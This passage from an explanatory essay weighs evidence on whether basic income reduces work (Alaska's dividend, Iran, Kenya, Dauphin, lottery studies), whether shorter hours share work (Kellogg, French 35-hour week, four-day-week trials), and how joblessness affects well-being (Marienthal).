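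The Los Angeles trial was the largest, but it lost 55 percent of its original participants, so its estimate is less reliable than its size suggests. The Chelsea payments were only about $400 a month for nine months, which may be too little to change anyone's decision about work. Of the four largest trials, OpenResearch's combines large payments, a long duration and few dropouts, so it should get more weight than a simple average would give it.

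Researchers define employment differently, and some count unpaid care at home. Corinth and Mayhew removed such cases where they could, but they could not separate unpaid care from paid work in a Baltimore trial.

#### What the reviewers agree on

In *Guaranteed Income Pilots*, a review for the Jain Family Institute, Landry (2024) concluded that the average results were consistent with guaranteed income not appreciably discouraging work. Corinth and Mayhew also found an average effect close to zero across all 30 trials. However, they put more trust in the four largest trials than more optimistic readers do. The results of those trials are closer to other research on how people respond to extra income, with a 10 percent increase in household income associated with a fall of about 1.8 percent in the number of people with jobs.

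They also warn against applying any of these figures directly to a national UBI. All 30 trials took place at least partly during or soon after the pandemic, when governments were making large emergency payments, jobs were returning quickly and prices were rising fast. They add that people might respond differently if AI had already transformed the labour market.

Corinth and Mayhew work at the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington. It takes no official positions, but many of its scholars are sceptical of unconditional benefits. Their paper lists the result of every trial, so readers who distrust their emphasis can weigh the trials themselves. The OpenResearch study received funding from Sam Altman, who has argued that automation may make a basic income necessary, but it still found that recipients worked less.

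## What happens when a whole population is paid for years?

Most people keep working when a whole population receives cash for years. Researchers have found little or no overall fall in work from such payments in Alaska, Iran and rural Kenya. The main exception is Dauphin, a Canadian town where labour market participation fell by 11 percentage points during an experiment in the 1970s.

Trials of a few hundred scattered people miss anything that depends on the whole community taking part. If everyone has more money to spend, local firms may hire more staff. If many neighbours cut their hours, others may feel freer to do the same. People may also make bigger changes to their lives when they expect the money to last. Studies of whole populations can pick up these effects, but the comparison group usually has to come from another place, and no two places are exactly alike.

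### Alaska's dividend

Alaska has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend since 1982. Jones and Marinescu (2022), in *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers*, trace the dividend to the oil boom of the 1970s, when legislators quickly spent a windfall of nearly $900 million. Voters responded in 1976 by amending the state constitution to create a permanent fund, which must receive at least 25 percent of the state's mineral royalties. Politicians can spend the fund's earnings from shares, bonds and property, but not the principal.

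The Alaska Permanent Fund held $91.9 billion at the end of June 2026, or about $124,000 for each of the state's 740,000 residents, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *APFC Board Approves Audited FY26 Financials and Advances FY28 Budget Proposal* (2026). The state may withdraw at most 5 percent of the fund's average value over five years, which comes to $4.0 billion for the current fiscal year, according to the corporation's *2026 Mid Fiscal Year Review* (2026). Even a fund this large for its population could not make employment optional, because if the legislature spent the full $4.0 billion on dividends, each resident would get only about $5,400 a year, less than half of what Andrew Yang proposed for every American adult.

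Jones and Marinescu studied whether the dividend changed how much Alaskans work. Because almost everyone in the state received it, they compared Alaska with a "synthetic Alaska", a weighted average of other states, including Utah, Wyoming and Washington. They chose the weights so that the average resembled Alaska between 1977 and 1981 in its employment rate, industries, ages and education. If the match was good, any gap that opened after 1982 could be an effect of the dividend.

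From 1982 to 2014, Alaska's employment rate was on average only 0.1 percentage points higher than synthetic Alaska's. The share of the population working part-time, which was about 10 percent before the dividend, was 1.8 points higher than synthetic Alaska's. To check whether chance could explain these gaps, Jones and Marinescu repeated the calculation 1,836 times for states and years in which no dividend began. About 94 percent of these comparisons produced a larger gap in employment than Alaska's, but only 2 percent produced a larger gap in part-time work.

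Some full-time workers, especially married women, may have used the dividend to go part-time, but the estimated increase in part-time work depends on which states Alaska is compared with. The increase shrinks to 1.1 percentage points, and could be due to chance, when the researchers use the same mix of states for both employment and part-time work. It almost disappears when they compare Alaska with Washington State alone. Some versions of the analysis also find that employment rose, so the extra part-timers could be people who previously had no job.

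The Alaskan study's results are consistent with anything from a 3.0 percentage point fall in employment to a 3.3 point rise. That range rules out a mass departure from work, but not a smaller decline. In the OpenResearch trial, $12,000 a year lowered employment by 4.1 points. The average Alaskan household received about $3,900 a year, so a proportionate effect would be a fall of about 1.3 points, which the Alaskan study could easily miss.

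Jones and Marinescu think the dividend discouraged some people from working, but that recipients' spending made up for it. They calculate from Swedish lottery data that a lifetime of dividends should lower employment by 1.7 percentage points. Other research suggests that spending the dividend in local shops and restaurants should raise employment by 1.0 point. The net result would be a fall of 0.7 points, well within their margin of error.

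They tested this explanation by comparing industries. Employment fell in industries that sell mainly outside Alaska, which gain little from local spending, and did not change in those that serve local customers. However, synthetic Alaska matched the real state very poorly in this comparison, and they call the result only suggestive.

If Alaska's dividend boosts spending in the state, much of that boost depends on where the money comes from. The dividend is funded by oil royalties and investments around the world, so it adds to what Alaskans can spend. A national UBI funded by taxes would take money from some shoppers while giving it to others, so it would raise total spending much less.

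### How legislators cut the dividend

For more than three decades, Alaska set the dividend by a formula based on the fund's returns over the previous five years. The dividend reached $2,072 in 2015. Oil revenue had fallen by then, and in 2016 politicians stopped following the formula. Alaska Public Media's *PFD announcement fanfare is gone as dividends are cut in half* (2017) reported that residents would receive $1,100 that year instead of more than $2,300. The Alaska Supreme Court ruled in 2017 that lawmakers could ignore the formula because it was not in the constitution.

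The gap has since widened. In 2025 residents received $1,000, while the formula would have given them about $3,800 (Bohrer, *Alaskans get money every year from the state's oil wealth fund*, 2025). After inflation, the $1,000 payment was the smallest dividend ever (Sabbatini, *Payment of $1,200 PFDs begins Oct. 1*, 2026). The latest payment is $1,200, including $200 of energy relief (Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division, *2026 PFD Amount*, 2026). The legislature could afford the extra $200 because the Iran war had raised oil prices.

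The fund itself has not run short. Alaska has no state income tax or sales tax, so the fund's earnings also pay for most of the state's general budget. In the spring of 2026, a dividend set by the formula would have cost nearly $2.5 billion (Smith, 2026, *Alaska House passes draft operating budget with a $1,500 PFD*). Republicans in the state House wanted to pay it, while the majority preferred to spend more on schools and other services. At $1,000 each, dividends use only about a sixth of the yearly withdrawal from the fund.

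Such a cut works like a tax of the same amount on every person. In 2025 a family of four received $11,200 less than under the formula, whether it earned $40,000 or $400,000. An income tax that raised the same revenue would have cost the poorer family far less. The journalist Brooks also noticed that since 2020, lawmakers have approved larger dividends in election years.

Alaskans own no shares in the fund as individuals, so each year's dividend depends on the legislature, just as a tax-funded payment would.

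### Iran's compensation for dearer energy

Iran introduced a much larger payment in the winter of 2010–11, when the government suddenly removed energy subsidies and compensated people with monthly cash deposits. The payments covered more than 70 million people and equalled 28 percent of median household income per person, according to *Cash transfers and labor supply* (Salehi-Isfahani and Mostafavi-Dehzooei, 2018).

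Salehi-Isfahani and Mostafavi-Dehzooei found no evidence that Iran's cash payments reduced work, except among young people with weak ties to the labour market. They were testing critics' claim that the money was making poor people lazy, and they followed the same households over time, comparing those that began receiving it at different dates. People in service jobs seem to have worked longer hours, perhaps because some used the cash to expand their businesses.

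Households gained less than the full 28 percent, however, because they also had to pay more for fuel and electricity. The income effect was therefore smaller than the payment suggests, particularly for families that used a lot of energy. Comparing early and late recipients also would not reveal any nationwide change in wages or prices caused by the scheme, because it would affect both groups. The evidence on whole-economy effects is therefore weaker than the number of recipients suggests.

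In an article for the International Growth Centre, the researchers wrote that the programme came very close to being a UBI, with the important difference that Iran funded it by raising energy prices rather than taxing earnings. An extra hour of work therefore paid the same as before, though the money bought less energy. Ending a subsidy for wasteful energy use may also make an economy more efficient, whereas higher income taxes usually make it less so.

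The payment soon lost much of its value because the government fixed it in rials and did not raise it in line with prices. At 30 percent inflation, which Iran exceeded in 2013, a fixed sum loses more than half its purchasing power in three years. The Milners had set their state bonus at a fixed percentage of income to avoid this problem.

### The Marshall Islands

On 26 November 2025, the Marshall Islands, a Pacific nation, began paying every citizen who lives there through a programme called Enra. The first quarterly payment was $201.92, according to Johnson in *Marshall Islands abuzz over 'UBI'*. People may spend the money as they like and do not have to work for it. The payments come to about $800 a year, which makes Enra a partial basic income.

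The money comes from a trust fund that the United States set up under the Compact of Free Association, its treaty with the Marshall Islands. RNZ's *Marshall Islands launches first universal basic income scheme to stop outward migration* puts the expected cost at about $30 million a year, none of it from local taxpayers.

By March 2026 the payment had fallen to about $160, probably because enrolment had grown while the trust fund still supplied a fixed $6.6 million a quarter. Johnson, in *Marshall Islands abuzz over universal basic income program*, reports that 33,119 people had enrolled by the end of September 2025, or about $200 each. RNZ mentions 40,000 people, which would reduce the payment to $165. As food and fuel prices soared, the World Bank agreed to add $1.6 million a quarter for the rest of the fiscal year. The Marianas Business Journal says this was meant to restore the original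 amount.

The programme is too new to provide good evidence about work. The Lowy Institute notes that formal jobs are limited and many people emigrate, so the programme's effect on migration may matter more than its effect on working hours. The institute also warns that reliance on the Compact leaves the country exposed to investment markets and to decisions made abroad.

### Kenya's twelve-year promise

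In Kenya, the charity GiveDirectly is testing whether it matters how long people expect payments to last. The trial covers 14,474 households in 295 villages, according to J-PAL's *The Effects of a Universal Basic Income during the Covid-19 Pandemic*. Starting in 2018, adults in one group of villages received $22.50 a month and were promised payments for 12 years. Adults in a second group received the same monthly amount for only two years, and those in a third received a single payment of about $500. A fourth group received nothing.

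After two years, all three groups of recipients had received roughly the same amount of money. The twelve-year group differed from the two-year group only in expecting ten more years of payments. Because whole villages received the money, the comparison also includes the effects of neighbours spending it at each other's businesses.

Banerjee, Faye and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Basic Income*, report the results of those first two years. Villages with the twelve-year promise had more businesses, and these earned more. People did not work less overall, but they moved from working for wages to working for themselves. The two-year payments had noticeably smaller effects on the local economy, while the lump sums did at least as well as the twelve-year promise. OPB's *It's one of the biggest experiments in fighting global poverty* (2023) reports that lump-sum recipients opened more businesses,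 and earned more from them, than people with the twelve-year promise.

Banerjee and colleagues explain this by the cost of starting a business. A sewing machine or a shop's first stock has to be paid for all at once, and poor villagers find it hard to save or borrow that much. A lump sum solves the problem directly. Someone expecting ten more years of income can also put this month's money into a business without fearing hunger next month, while someone whose payments are about to stop has good reason to hold on to the cash.

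These results favour lump sums for people who lack the money to start a business. They are less helpful for deciding how to support people for life, because a lump sum, unlike a monthly income, can run out. They also come from very poor villages where a little equipment makes a person's labour much more productive. In a highly automated economy, a new shop or workshop would have to compete with machines.

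### Dauphin, where the whole town could take part

Mincome, a Canadian experiment with a negative income tax, ran in Manitoba from 1974 to 1979. *Manitoba’s Mincome experiment*, from the Canadian Museum for Human Rights, describes its two main sites. In Winnipeg, researchers chose 1,200 low-income households at random. Dauphin, a small town in the west of the province, was a "saturation site", where every family could take part. The experiment ended without a final report, and much of the Dauphin data went unanalysed for decades.

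Calnitsky and Latner (2015), in *Basic Income in a Small Town*, eventually used some of these data to measure the effect on work, and found that labour market participation fell by 11.3 percentage points. They attribute about 30 percent of the fall, or some 3 points, to living in a community where everyone was eligible. An ordinary trial of scattered households could have detected the kind of response that makes up the other 8 points.

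A community effect of this sort is plausible, because people who stop work may face less disapproval if others have stopped too, and they have more company during the day. If the effect holds generally, trials such as OpenResearch's understate how much people would cut back on work under a national scheme. Alaska's extra spending pushes in the opposite direction, and one town and one state are too little evidence to say which effect would be larger across a country.

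The fall in Dauphin is much larger than any fall consistent with Jones and Marinescu's estimates for Alaska, but the payments were very different. Mincome guaranteed families a basic standard of living and, like any negative income tax, reduced the payment as they earned more. Alaska's dividend is small, and residents keep all of it however much they earn.

Dauphin's guarantee also lasted only about three years, which could have distorted the result in either direction. A father with a secure job might refuse to give it up for a payment that would soon end, while a young mother or a student might take time off while the payments lasted. Local events such as a bad harvest or a factory closure can also affect a single town's employment, and their effects are hard to separate from those of the payments.

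### Lottery winners

Lottery prizes can be large and permanent, and they barely change what the winner earns for an extra hour of work, so they provide good evidence on the income effect. They provide no evidence on community effects, because a few winners are not enough to change a town.

Guido Imbens, Donald Rubin and Bruce Sacerdote studied people who played the Massachusetts lottery in the 1980s. The lottery paid its big prizes in yearly instalments over 20 years, much like a basic income with an end date. In 2001 they reported that winners earned about 11 cents less for each dollar they received.

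David Cesarini and colleagues (2017) used Swedish records to follow a much larger group of lottery players. Winners' yearly earnings fell by about 1 percent of the prize and stayed lower. Jones and Marinescu summarise the study as finding that a gain of $140,000 lowered employment by about 2 percentage points, and that the response grew in proportion to the prize.

American tax records suggest a far stronger response. In *How Americans Respond to Idiosyncratic and Exogenous Changes in Household Wealth*, Golosov, Graber and colleagues (2023) found that households worked less and earned about 50 cents less for each extra dollar of unearned income. They also paid 10 cents less in tax, which left them with 60 cents more to spend.

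These figures differ more than the behaviour they measure, because the researchers divide the lost earnings by different amounts. Suppose a Swedish winner of 1,000,000 earns 10,000 less each year, which is 1 percent of the prize. If the winner invests the prize at 3 percent and spreads it over 40 years, it provides about 43,000 a year, and the lost earnings are 23 percent of that. The American figure of 50 cents is a share of this kind of yearly income.

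The studies also measure different people. Golosov and colleagues counted everyone's earnings in the household, while Imbens and his co-authors counted only the winner's. Partners often work less too, as they did in the OpenResearch trial. Tax records also include winners who would not have answered a survey. These differences probably explain part of the gap between 11 and 50 cents, but there is no good reason to think they explain all of it.

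The remaining uncertainty has large consequences for a national scheme. If a household received $12,000 a year for life, it would earn about $1,300 less each year according to the Massachusetts estimate, and $6,000 less according to the estimate from tax records.

### If machines did most of the work

None of these places had run out of jobs. An Alaskan who left work could usually find another job later, and a Kenyan with a new sewing machine had customers. The studies measure how people respond when they can choose between a job and more free time. They contain no evidence about people whom nobody will hire at a decent wage.

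No country has yet taxed itself to pay everyone enough to live on. The payments in Alaska and the Marshall Islands are small. Iran's was larger, but inflation eroded its value. Dauphin's guarantee was enough for families to live on, but it was temporary and the rest of Canada paid for it. Elsewhere, the money came from oil, higher energy prices, an American trust fund or foreign donors.

More importantly, lost hours would cost less output as machines took over more of the work. The simplified version of Korinek and Suh's model, with its 100 workers and varying number of machines, gives a sense of the difference:

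| Machines | Tasks only people can do | Labour share | Output lost if people work 10 percent less | Output lost if half the workers stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 40% | 57% | 6% | 36% |
| 2,000 | 10% | 20% | 2% | 17% |
| 2,000 | 0% | 5% | 0.5% | 2% |

A fall in work as large as the one seen in Dauphin would be expensive in the first row, which resembles a present-day economy, but would hardly matter in the last. Evidence that people work less on a basic income is therefore a serious objection to a generous payment now but a weak one after full automation.

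The middle row shows that work can still matter when machines do most of it. Only a tenth of the tasks still need people, but output would fall by a sixth if half the workers stopped, because machines could not take over the tasks they left. Employers would offer high wages for these tasks, which would persuade many people to stay. But if the tasks needed years of training, it would matter a great deal who left. A hospital might struggle to replace even one surgeon, whereas a thousand cashiers could retire with little effect on anyone else.

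## Could the remaining work be shared through shorter hours?

Shorter hours can spread work among more people as long as employers still need plenty of labour. But governments and unions that cut the working week have usually kept weekly pay the same, which makes each hour of labour more expensive. The best studies find that such cuts have created few extra jobs, if any.

### The arithmetic of sharing work

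Suppose a company has 100 employees who each work 40 hours a week, or 4,000 hours in all. It buys machines and now needs only 3,000 hours of work. It can dismiss 25 people and leave the rest on 40 hours, or keep everyone and cut the week to 30 hours.

At 20 an hour, a full week's pay used to be 800. If the hourly rate stays the same, everyone now earns 600, a quarter less. If the company keeps paying 800 for the shorter week, an hour of work costs it 26.67, a third more. Its weekly wage bill would still be 80,000 for the same output, so it could afford this if the machines were free. But machines cost money, and dismissing 25 people instead would cut the wage bill to 60,000. Shorter hours at full pay give the gain from the machines to the workers, so they usually require a union, a law or an exceptionally generous owner.

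Some costs depend on the number of employees, not on their hours. If it costs 100 a week to train, insure and manage each person, the company pays 7,500 for 75 people on 40 hours and 10,000 for 100 people on 30 hours. It therefore has a reason to prefer the smaller workforce even if everyone accepts lower weekly pay. That reason grows stronger as the work runs out:

| Hours the company needs | Hours for each of 100 workers | Weekly pay at 20 an hour | Hourly rate that keeps pay at 800 | Fixed cost per hour |
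|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 40 | 800 | 20.00 | 2.50 |
| 3,000 | 30 | 600 | 26.67 | 3.33 |
| 1,500 | 15 | 300 | 53.33 | 6.67 |
| 400 | 4 | 80 | 200.00 | 25.00 |

The third row is the fifteen-hour week that Keynes predicted. In the last row, each worker earns 80 a week, and the fixed cost per hour is higher than the wage. A law could require weekly pay of 800, but then the company would pay 225 for each hour and would try hard to automate the last 400 hours. By that stage, competition from machines might also have pushed the hourly wage far below 20. When employers need almost no labour, people must get most of their income from sources other than work, however they divide the hours.

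Differences in skill cause trouble much earlier. Suppose the 100 employees are 50 engineers and 50 clerks, and the machines take over 1,000 hours of clerical work. A 30-hour week for everyone would leave 500 hours of engineering undone, while the clerks would be idle for 500 hours. The clerks could share their remaining work at 20 hours each, on half pay, but they could not take over the engineers' work without years of training.

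James Meade, who had proposed a social dividend in 1935, later doubted that people would share the remaining work. In 1965 he predicted that automated industries would need only a small part of the workforce, and that everyone else would compete for badly paid jobs as servants to the machines' owners. The economist Benjamin Friedman revives this prediction in *Work and Consumption in an Era of Unbalanced Technological Advance* (2015). He finds it more likely than the leisure Keynes expected, because Keynes did not explain in his essay what would keep wages high enough for people to live on fifteen hours' work a week.

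### Keynes's forecast against the record

Working hours had been falling for decades when Keynes published *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* in 1930. In what are now rich countries, the average worker's hours fell from between 2,700 and 3,500 a year in the late nineteenth century to between 1,300 and 1,800 recently, according to Our World in Data's *Working hours in wealthy countries have been reduced by half*. *The Decline of Working Hours, in the Long Run and Recently* (Economist Writing Every Day, 2023) reports that hours have fallen since 1870 by 43 percent in the United States and 59 percent in Germany. But a fifteen-hour week comes to only 780 hours a year even without holidays, so no rich country is close to it.

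In the United States, the average full-time week fell from 69 hours in 1830 to 47 in 1930 and just under 39 in 1970. It then stopped falling. According to Friedman, it was 38.5 hours in both 1980 and 2012.

Keynes's forecast for leisure would have been too optimistic even if the old trend had continued. The American work week had shortened by 22 hours, or about a third, in the hundred years before his forecast. Another fall of 22 hours would have brought it to about 25 hours by 2030, and another fall of a third to about 32. Friedman is therefore generous in describing the forecast as roughly consistent with the previous century. American output per person, however, has grown about as fast as Keynes's most optimistic figure.

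### Why the American week stopped shrinking

One explanation is that people prefer more goods to more free time. They get used to each improvement in their standard of living and want another, or they want what their neighbours have. Some luxuries also become necessities. Once a city has been built around the car, its residents need one to get to work.

Another explanation is that work has become less unpleasant, so people have less reason to want shorter hours. In 1870 nearly half of American workers were farmers or farm labourers, compared with about 1 percent today.

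Friedman accepts that these things matter but notes that they all existed long before 1970, while hours were still falling. He puts more weight on inequality. Between 1947 and 1973, median American family income grew by 2.8 percent a year after inflation. Over the next four decades it grew by only 0.3 percent a year, and the average hourly wage of workers below supervisor level fell by 5 percent. Keynes had assumed that people would work less because they were much richer, but most American families were not getting much richer.

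This fits the timing in the United States well, but it cannot be the whole explanation. Inequality has widened in nearly all rich countries, as Friedman notes, yet hours kept falling in several of them after they stopped falling in the United States. His argument also implies that the best-paid Americans, whose incomes kept rising, should have kept shortening their week, but long hours are common among American lawyers, bankers and surgeons.

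Unions and laws probably account for part of the difference between countries, since few employees can arrange a 30-hour week at the same hourly rate on their own. German unions bargained for shorter weeks in the 1980s, and France cut the week by law, while the United States has kept the 40-hour standard it adopted before the Second World War. The annual figures exaggerate the contrast somewhat, because they also fall when more people take part-time jobs.

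### Kellogg's six-hour day

On 1 December 1930, the cereal manufacturer W. K. Kellogg replaced three eight-hour shifts at his plant in Battle Creek, Michigan, with four six-hour shifts to create jobs during the Depression. Two years later, Hugo Black introduced his thirty-hour bill in the Senate.

*A Study of a Change from 8 to 6 Hours of Work* (Best, 1933), written for the US Women's Bureau, reports that the number of women on the payroll rose from 298 to 415 within about two months. Dividing the same hours into shorter shifts would have raised the number to only 397, so the women's total hours also rose slightly. The company could afford this partly because it no longer had to stop for meals or run a large cafeteria. Managers also reported that workers produced a little more at every station, which spread the cost of the building and machinery over more goods.

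The company and its workers shared the cost. Kellogg raised women's hourly rates by 12.5 percent at once and by the same amount a year later, but keeping weekly pay unchanged would have required a rise of a third. The historian Benjamin Hunnicutt, writing for the Context Institute, says that wages returned to their old level in the second year. But Best's payroll records show that 77 percent of the women earned less in April 1932 than before the change, though most of those had lost less than a fifth of their pay.

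Of the 249 women who had tried both schedules and gave an opinion, 77 percent preferred six hours, mainly because they had more time for their homes and for leisure. Almost all the rest mentioned the lower pay. Widowed, separated and divorced women were about twice as likely as the others not to prefer six hours, perhaps because they had no second wage to rely on.

The six-hour day lasted 54 years in some departments. Managers turned against it in the late 1930s, partly because the cost of each employee's pension and insurance had risen and the union resisted reducing these benefits in line with hours. The plant went back to eight hours during the war, but workers voted three to one in 1945 and again in 1946 for the shorter shift. Departments then gradually switched to eight hours, led by senior skilled men who wanted more pay. In 1984 the company threatened to move most of the plant's jobs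 elsewhere, and the last six-hour workers, most of them women, voted to give up the shorter shift.

Hunnicutt blames a cultural change in which managers and senior men came to treat work as the centre of life and free time as something for women. That may explain why so many men changed their minds after the war. But his account also includes rising fixed costs and a direct threat to jobs, which would have put pressure on the scheme even if nobody's values had changed.

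Kellogg's plant was a single successful factory, and Best had no similar plant with an eight-hour day to compare it with. If Kellogg sold more cereal by taking customers from other producers, some of the new jobs in Battle Creek may have replaced jobs elsewhere.

### What happened when Germany and France cut the week

From 1985, West German unions negotiated shorter standard hours in one industry after another, hoping to create jobs. In *Has Work-Sharing Worked in Germany?*, Hunt (1999) compared industries that cut hours by different amounts. Hourly wages rose enough to make up for the lost hours, as the unions had promised their members. Hunt concluded that work-sharing "may have reduced employment" between 1984 and 1994.

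The example at the start of this section assumed that the company needs 3,000 hours of work whatever they cost. In practice, a company that has to pay a third more for each hour will look for ways to use fewer. It may raise prices and lose customers, or buy another machine.

France reduced its standard week from 40 hours to 39 in 1982. *Employed 40 Hours or Not Employed* estimates that between 2 and 4 percent of the affected workers lost their jobs because of the cut. Minimum-wage workers were the most likely to lose their jobs, because their employers could not cut their monthly pay to match the shorter hours.

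In 1998 France announced a larger cut, from 39 hours a week to 35 with no loss of pay, which would raise the cost of an hour of work by 11.4 percent. The law took effect in 2000 for firms with more than 20 employees and in 2002 for smaller ones. The government also cut payroll taxes on low-paid jobs in firms that signed agreements to reduce hours.

*The Effects of a Shorter Workweek on Employment, Output, and Productivity* (Carry, Montialoux and colleagues, 2026) uses the gap between the two dates to compare firms that had 22 to 48 employees before the reform with firms that had 10 to 18. By 2001 total hours had fallen by 6 percent in the larger firms relative to the smaller ones, but the number of jobs had not changed. If firms had shared out the work fully, total hours would have stayed the same and jobs would have risen by about 6 percent.

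The shorter week reduced employment, but the payroll tax cuts made up for the losses. Employment fell by about 4 percent in firms that had many full-time workers, and so had to cut a lot of hours, but had few workers with wages low enough to qualify for the tax cut. Carry and colleagues find the same figure for the shorter week alone when they statistically separate the two effects across all the firms. Less skilled workers bore the losses. Each job saved by the tax cuts cost the government 63 percent of a year's wage.

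French workers gained a good deal of free time, and output fell by only about 1 percent because they got more done per hour. But the reform did not achieve its main purpose, which was to reduce unemployment. The comparison covers only the first two years of the law, and over a longer period firms might have hired more people or replaced more workers with machines.

#### The comparison with Alsace-Moselle

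French economists had already argued for years about whether the 35-hour week created jobs. Early studies credited it with 300,000 to 400,000. Chemin and Wasmer (2009), in *Using Alsace-Moselle Local Laws to Build a Difference-in-Differences Estimation Strategy*, tested this by comparing Alsace-Moselle with the rest of France. Alsace-Moselle, which belonged to Germany from 1871 to 1918, still has Good Friday and 26 December as extra public holidays. For a time, employers there could count these days towards the reduction in hours, so they had to cut the week only to 35 hours and 21 minutes. If shorter hours created jobs, employment should have grown a little less there than in the rest of France, but Chemin and Wasmer found no significant difference.

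Godechot (2016), in *L'Alsace-Moselle peut-elle décider des 35 heures ?*, found an error in their computer code. The software treated missing values as larger than any number, so the code classified everyone whose employer's size was unknown as working in a large firm. In four of the years studied, this was the entire sample. After correcting the error and accounting for Alsace-Moselle's position on the German border, Godechot found that hours had fallen as much there as elsewhere, so the comparison could not show how shorter hours affected jobs.

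The test would have been weak even without the error, because twenty-one minutes is only about 9 percent of a four-hour cut. If the full reform had raised employment by 2 percent, the difference between Alsace-Moselle and the rest of France would have been less than 0.2 percent, which a labour survey could easily miss.

#### Other countries

The result from the larger French study fits what happened elsewhere. In a column for CEPR, a network of economists, Batut, Garnero and Tondini describe their study of working-hours reforms in Portugal, Italy, France, Belgium and Slovenia between 1996 and 2002. They compared industries where many people worked longer than the new limit with industries where few did. Hours per worker fell, but employment did not rise. Their best estimate is that employment fell slightly, which could be due to chance.

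All these reforms raised the cost of labour as well as shortening the week, so they are poor evidence about a scheme in which pay falls along with hours. Such a scheme would give employers less reason to cut jobs, but low-paid workers could not live on their reduced wages unless a basic income or some other payment made up the difference.

Governments are still passing laws that shorten the working week without cutting pay. Carry and colleagues report that in 2026 Mexico adopted a cut from 48 hours to 40, with no loss of pay and no payroll tax cut for employers. When fully in force, it will raise the hourly cost of labor by 20 percent, nearly twice the French increase. Spain's parliament blocked a shorter week in 2025, and a Brazilian proposal was still pending in July 2026.

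### The four-day-week trials

Recent trials of shorter hours have had a different aim. *Assessing health, wellbeing, and working life impacts of a 4-day week* describes their usual model as "100–80–100", in which people do 100 percent of their previous work in 80 percent of the time for 100 percent of their pay. Three of the best-known trials were these:

| Trial | Participants | Comparison group | Reduction in hours |
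|---|---|---|---|
| Iceland, 2015–2020 | About 2,500 public employees | 354 people | From 40 a week to 35 or 36 |
| United Kingdom, 2022 | About 2,900 people in 61 organisations | None | 20 percent |
| Six countries, published 2025 | About 2,900 people in 141 organisations | About 290 people in 12 companies | 20 percent planned, about 5 hours a week on average |

The Icelandic trials took place in the city of Reykjavík and in the national government, at workplaces including offices, schools and hospitals. According to *Exploring the health and well-being benefits of reduced working hours*, participants reported less stress, better health and more time with their families. The researchers did not adjust for other differences between the participants and the comparison group.

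The British trial ran for six months from June 2022. About 1,970 employees answered the first survey and 1,680 answered the last, which left out more than 40 percent of the trial's workforce. The trial also had no comparison group, which further weakens the evidence.

Wen Fan of Boston College and her colleagues ran the largest study, in Australia, Canada, Ireland, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. Euronews (2025) reports that companies spent two months reorganising their work before they cut hours, for instance by making collaboration more efficient. After six months of shorter hours, employees reported less burnout, more job satisfaction and better mental and physical health. The 12 companies that had not changed their hours saw no comparable improvement. Fan had worried that rushing to finish five days' work in four would make people more stressed, but she told Scientific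 American that stress had fallen.

HealthDay's *Four-Day Work Week Benefits Workers, Employers, Study Says* reports that people whose hours fell most also improved most. This makes it more likely that the shorter week helped, and not just the excitement of taking part. Better sleep and less fatigue seem to explain much of the gain.

The main weakness is that the companies volunteered. A company that expects a four-day week to go badly will not sign up, so the results are a poor guide to what would happen if a law covered every hospital, restaurant and warehouse. New Atlas points out that the comparison companies were all American, and many were non-profits or social services. Employees also rated their own well-being. They knew their employer was deciding whether to keep the shorter week, which gave them a reason to report good results and to work especially hard for six months.

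Even a perfect trial of this kind would not show whether shorter hours create jobs, because the trial succeeds only if the employer doesn't need more workers. Suppose 100 people go from 40 hours a week to 32. If they produce no more per hour than before, their employer must hire and pay another 25 people to keep up output. If they produce 25 percent more per hour, the employer can afford to keep everyone's pay the same but has no reason to hire anybody.

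Campaigners often promise both higher productivity and more jobs from shorter hours, but a larger gain in one means a smaller gain in the other. If workers produce as much in four days as they did in five, the shorter week benefits them but doesn't help people who have lost their jobs to machines.

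## Can people live well without a job?

People can live well without a job, as many retired people do. But people who want work and can't find it are usually much less happy than people with jobs, and the lost wage may be only part of the reason. A job also gives people a routine, company, status and a purpose, and a basic income replaces only the wage. Some of the harm might disappear if few people had jobs, because nobody would then stand out for lacking one.

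### Marienthal

The study that shaped this debate took place in Marienthal, an Austrian village about 20 miles from Vienna that depended on a textile factory. The factory closed in 1929. Lazarsfeld (1932), in *An unemployed village*, reports that only 80 of the 1,500 inhabitants had work when his team studied the village. The team did not want to arrive as reporters, so they collected information while handing out clothes, running a sewing class and arranging medical help. They kept records on 478 families (Migrant Knowledge, 2020).

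In *Marienthal* (1933), Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel describe unemployed villagers who had mostly resigned themselves to decline, although many socialists of the time expected mass unemployment to make workers rebel. The villagers stopped reading newspapers even when they got them free. They left their political organisations, and they borrowed half as many library books as before, although they had far more time to read.

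The unemployed men lost track of time, and Jahoda and colleagues called their leisure a "tragic gift". One man of 33, filling in a sheet on how he had spent each hour of a day, wrote for part of his morning, "in the meantime midday comes around". The researchers also watched from behind a window and counted how often people stopped as they walked down the main street. About two-thirds of the men stopped at least twice, compared with a sixth of the women.

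The women still had households to run, and Jahoda and colleagues considered them unpaid rather than unemployed. Their sense of time had not broken down. Yet many wanted to go back to the factory, including some who remembered doing housework half the night after a shift. One 29-year-old woman said she wanted to return not only for the money but also because she felt shut in alone at home. These women had kept a routine and a purpose, but they missed company.

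Marienthal is weaker evidence about a world with a basic income, because its people were desperately poor. Household income had fallen to about a quarter of its former level, and half of all suppers were just coffee and a little bread. Relief payments shrank over time and could stop. Families the researchers classed as "unbroken" had an average of 34 schillings a month per adult or equivalent, while "apathetic" families had 19. Poverty could explain much of that apathy, although families with more energy may also have found more income. About 60 people, probably among the most enterprising, had already emigrated.

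The researchers' politics may also have influenced what they saw. Clavey (2019) places the study within the Austrian Marxism of the period, and many of the team were socialists who believed strongly in meaningful work. But the stops on the main street and the library loans are hard to explain as bias.

### Jahoda's theory and Fryer's reply

Jahoda later turned these observations into a theory of why unemployment hurts. She argued in the early 1980s that besides the obvious function of earning money, a job has five less obvious ones: it structures the day, brings people into contact with others outside the family, involves them in a shared purpose, gives them a status and keeps them active. Clubs and churches do some of this too, but people can easily stay away from them, whereas the need for a wage gets people to work even when they would rather not go.

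The psychologist David Fryer replied that unemployment harms people mainly by taking away control over their lives. Someone who has little money and has to satisfy officials can't plan ahead or act on a plan.

Jahoda's theory implies that people who receive a basic income but have no job will still lack most of what they need, whereas Fryer's implies that a secure, unconditional income will repair much of the damage. Jahoda's theory therefore supports offering people jobs. Marienthal itself has recently had a job guarantee, which EconFIP's *Welfare for the 21st century* (2026) compares with basic income.

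### Lost income, stigma and being out of step

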